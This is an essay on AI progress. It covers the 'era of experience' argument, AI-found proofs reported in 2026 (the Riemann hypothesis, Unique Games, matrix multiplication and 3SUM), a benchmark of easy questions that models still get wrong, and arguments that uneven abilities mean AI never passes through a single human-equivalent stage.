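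David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI has to move beyond human data. They thought developers had used up most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, or soon would. They also argued that human data can't contain new theorems, technologies or scientific discoveries, because nobody has made them yet.

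Their solution is for agents to learn mainly from the results of their actions, over months or years, with rewards that come from the world instead of a person's opinion of a plan. A health assistant, for example, might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

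They also argue from history against imitating human reasoning. A machine trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physics by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To get past such ideas, either machine would have had to make predictions, test them and learn from the results.

Events since then support their claim that models need experience more than their claim that models must stop relying on human data. The models that produced the mathematics of autumn 2026 relied heavily on human results. Outside mathematics and programming, feedback is often slow. A health assistant that recommends a diet may have to wait a year to learn whether it worked, and other changes in the user's life, such as a new job, may make the diet's effect hard to identify.

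### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the conjecture that a certain function equals zero only at points on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The positions of these zeros determine how closely the number of primes up to a given size follows a simple formula. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis and of a more general version, which he had found with the company's model Claude.

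The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, by the mathematician Rubinstein (2026), records further checks, including one where an independent program went through the nearly 1.5 million declarations that the main theorems depend on.

Alpöge had prepared for this problem since his student days. He noticed that two quite different ideas worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then took the lead. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes his remark that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and says that this result, unlike other recent ones by AI, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. An expert working with a machine is closer to Vinge's intelligence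 amplification than to a machine mind working alone.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts:

1. Number theory supplies an upper bound on certain weighted sums over the primes, which holds throughout long stretches of the number line.
2. If the function had a zero to the right of the special line, those sums would break the bound somewhere in such a stretch. So there is no zero on that side.
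3. The function has a symmetry that would turn any zero on the left into one on the right. So there is none on the left either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first part, which relies on long chains of an existing construction called a theta lift. The step that most astonished Alpöge was Claude's suggestion to make the chain about √*X* links long for a sum over numbers up to *X*. For sums up to a million, that is about a thousand links.

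The proof uses tools that people developed. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that on a very early look it appears to use the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory. Alpöge describes the argument as descended from one Sergei Stepanov used on an easier version of the problem. But nobody had combined these tools in this way, and experts could not follow Alpöge's outline. One told Quanta Magazine that the outline reads as if "written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

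Much of the proof's strangeness may come from unnecessary material. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. The shorter proof is still not an explanation. A working guide that Rubinstein wrote with the help of several AI models had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still rested on thirteen unproved assumptions that stand in for parts of the Lean code.

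### Results with less guidance

The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October 2026, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. For many problems of finding the best arrangement of something, computer scientists know efficient methods that get reasonably close. The conjecture implies that doing even slightly better than a standard method is as hard as solving a huge family of problems believed to have no fast solution.

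People seem to have guided this work much less. Torres cites a Quanta report that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge worked with Claude for months. The proof had a Lean certificate, but the day after its release almost nobody had understood any of the 372 results. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

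Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the method unlike anything people had tried. In messages on Aaronson's blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, she describes a "completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, and calls it "some alien craziness". She thinks there may be another proof that uses a more natural code, which would show that the theorem can be proved without these alien features.

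A third result is easier to compare with human work. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A simple method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers, and many computer scientists had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered it to 1.9992. For a million numbers, that saves about 1% of the steps at best, so the result matters in theory but not in practice. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two authors understood its methods well enough to simplify and strengthen it.

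The models' results have also contradicted expert opinion. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses the number of steps needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers, which grows roughly as *n* to some power. Aaronson had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that the best possible exponent is 2. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4, whereas a model that only repeated the prevailing expert opinion would have answered 2.

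A day earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of another long-standing conjecture, which is that the permanent of a table of numbers is much harder to compute than a similar quantity called the determinant. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof gives the stronger bound. Since two companies reached the same theorem on the same day, such results probably don't depend on one gifted person guiding the model or on one lucky run.

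Some AI mathematics looks quite ordinary. Tao lists a proof about fluids, written with heavy AI use, that follows one of the approaches mathematicians had expected to work. In May, OpenAI's model disproved a conjecture in geometry with a solution no human had found. Tim Gowers, quoted by Quanta Magazine, observed that the model used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans".

The models are uneven even within mathematics. A good graduate student could not have found the Riemann or Unique Games proof but would have written a clearer paper. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Claude's written version of the Riemann proof ran to some 60,000 pages. Its first theorem is that a number other than ½ is either greater or smaller than ½. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she needed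 AI help to read it.

### Failures at easy questions

On the day OpenAI settled the exponent for matrix multiplication, Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. When the models had to answer correctly on every repeated try and every close variant of a question, the average fell to 86%.

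Small error rates compound quickly. A model that is right 97% of the time, with each error independent of the others, gets five answers in a row right only 86% of the time. This calculation is only a comparison and doesn't describe how the exam works, but it shows why a drop of this size needn't mean that the models fail to understand the questions. The drop still matters in practice, because a person who can add two numbers can generally do it again.

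Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. More time to reason helped far less with these questions than with text questions, perhaps because reasoning can't recover a detail that the model failed to see. Household robots need vision constantly, unlike models doing written mathematics, which hardly need it.

Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. Their own exam has the opposite bias, because they based its questions on ones that some model had already got wrong. The exam is therefore useful for finding weaknesses but poorly suited to estimating how often models fail at everyday requests.

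### Scoring a model against a human profile

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how close models are to human equivalence. They define artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They scored models on ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, using adapted human tests and giving each ability a maximum of 10 points.

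GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but 4 out of 10 in visual processing and 0 in storing new long-term memories. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so these scores no longer describe current AI.

Each ability's score is capped at 10 points, so the total is unsuitable for identifying a stage at which AI is roughly equal to people. GPT-5 already scored 10 in mathematics, so a model that could prove the Unique Games Conjecture would score no higher. A machine with a total of 100 would be at least human-level in all ten abilities, but it might be about equal to people or far above them in nine of the ten.

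The invented scores below extend the earlier example of arithmetic and conversation to three abilities and add a cap. People again score 100 in each.

| Version | Proving theorems | Writing software | Understanding pictures | Average | Average with scores capped at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 130 | 90 | 50 | 90 | 80 |
| 3 | 250 | 160 | 75 | 162 | 92 |
| 4 | 500 | 300 | 110 | 303 | 100 |

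Version 3 exceeds people in two abilities but still trails them in the third, and no version is close to 100 in all three. The plain average again crosses 100 too early, between versions 2 and 3. The capped average doesn't reach 100 until version 4, which proves theorems five times as well as people, though that ratio may not mean anything.

More frequent releases would not change this. If the scores rise steadily between versions 3 and 4, the machine's understanding of pictures reaches 100 when its other scores are about 430 and 260. The machine therefore never goes through a human-equivalent stage, in the sense of roughly equalling people on all three measures at once.

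Even without a single scale, one mind can be called more able than another if it is at least as good in every ability and better in at least one. By this definition, version 4 is more able than people, and people are more able than version 1, but versions 2 and 3 are neither more nor less able than people. The order among the versions is still clear, so someone who rejects a single scale can still see that machines are improving.

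Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect uneven ability to be normal for AI, even within one field. A machine might combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make, such as those that *Humanity's First Exam* tests for.

They object to a single scale because no way of weighting abilities is the right one. This objection is strongest against a precise ranking. Somebody hiring an assistant can reasonably call one candidate better overall, since the job determines how much each ability counts. But different jobs give different rankings, whereas human equivalence was supposed to be a single stage that a machine reaches once.

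### Whether the weakest ability sets the limit

Defenders of a human-equivalent stage can answer that a machine's strengths are of little use while it has a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest part. They say that a system with a total score of 90 but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do.

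Suppose a job has twenty steps, all of which must succeed. A machine does nineteen of them correctly 99.9% of the time, but the other requires reading a diagram, which it does correctly only half the time. It therefore completes the job 49% of the time. Perfecting the diagram step would raise this to 98%, compared with only 50% for perfecting the other nineteen. A company that wanted to leave the machine to work alone would have to improve its diagram reading first.

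This is a good reason to expect superhuman mathematicians long before machines that can run a factory unaided. It also fits the record so far, in which people choose the problems, supply the judgement that models lack and notice when something has gone wrong.

But the limit applies only to work that needs the weak ability and has no substitute for it. A person can describe the diagram to the machine or supply the same information as a file. Hendrycks and colleagues note that developers use a model's ability to handle very long texts to make up for its lack of lasting memory, though they regard this as hiding the weakness rather than fixing it.

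One weak ability delays the day when a machine can do a job alone, but it doesn't create a stage at which the machine equals people, because the machine's other abilities can keep improving in the meantime. Once someone fixes the machine's vision in the example, it goes from failing at half its jobs to doing nearly all of them, and by then it may be far better than any person at the other nineteen steps.

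A defender could instead judge a machine by its results, and call it human-equivalent when it does people's jobs about as well as they do, whatever its mix of strengths and weaknesses. A machine could well match people in particular jobs. For it to match them in every job at once, its weaknesses would have to offset its strengths to about the same degree in law, surgery and plumbing, and nothing in how developers train these models makes that likely.
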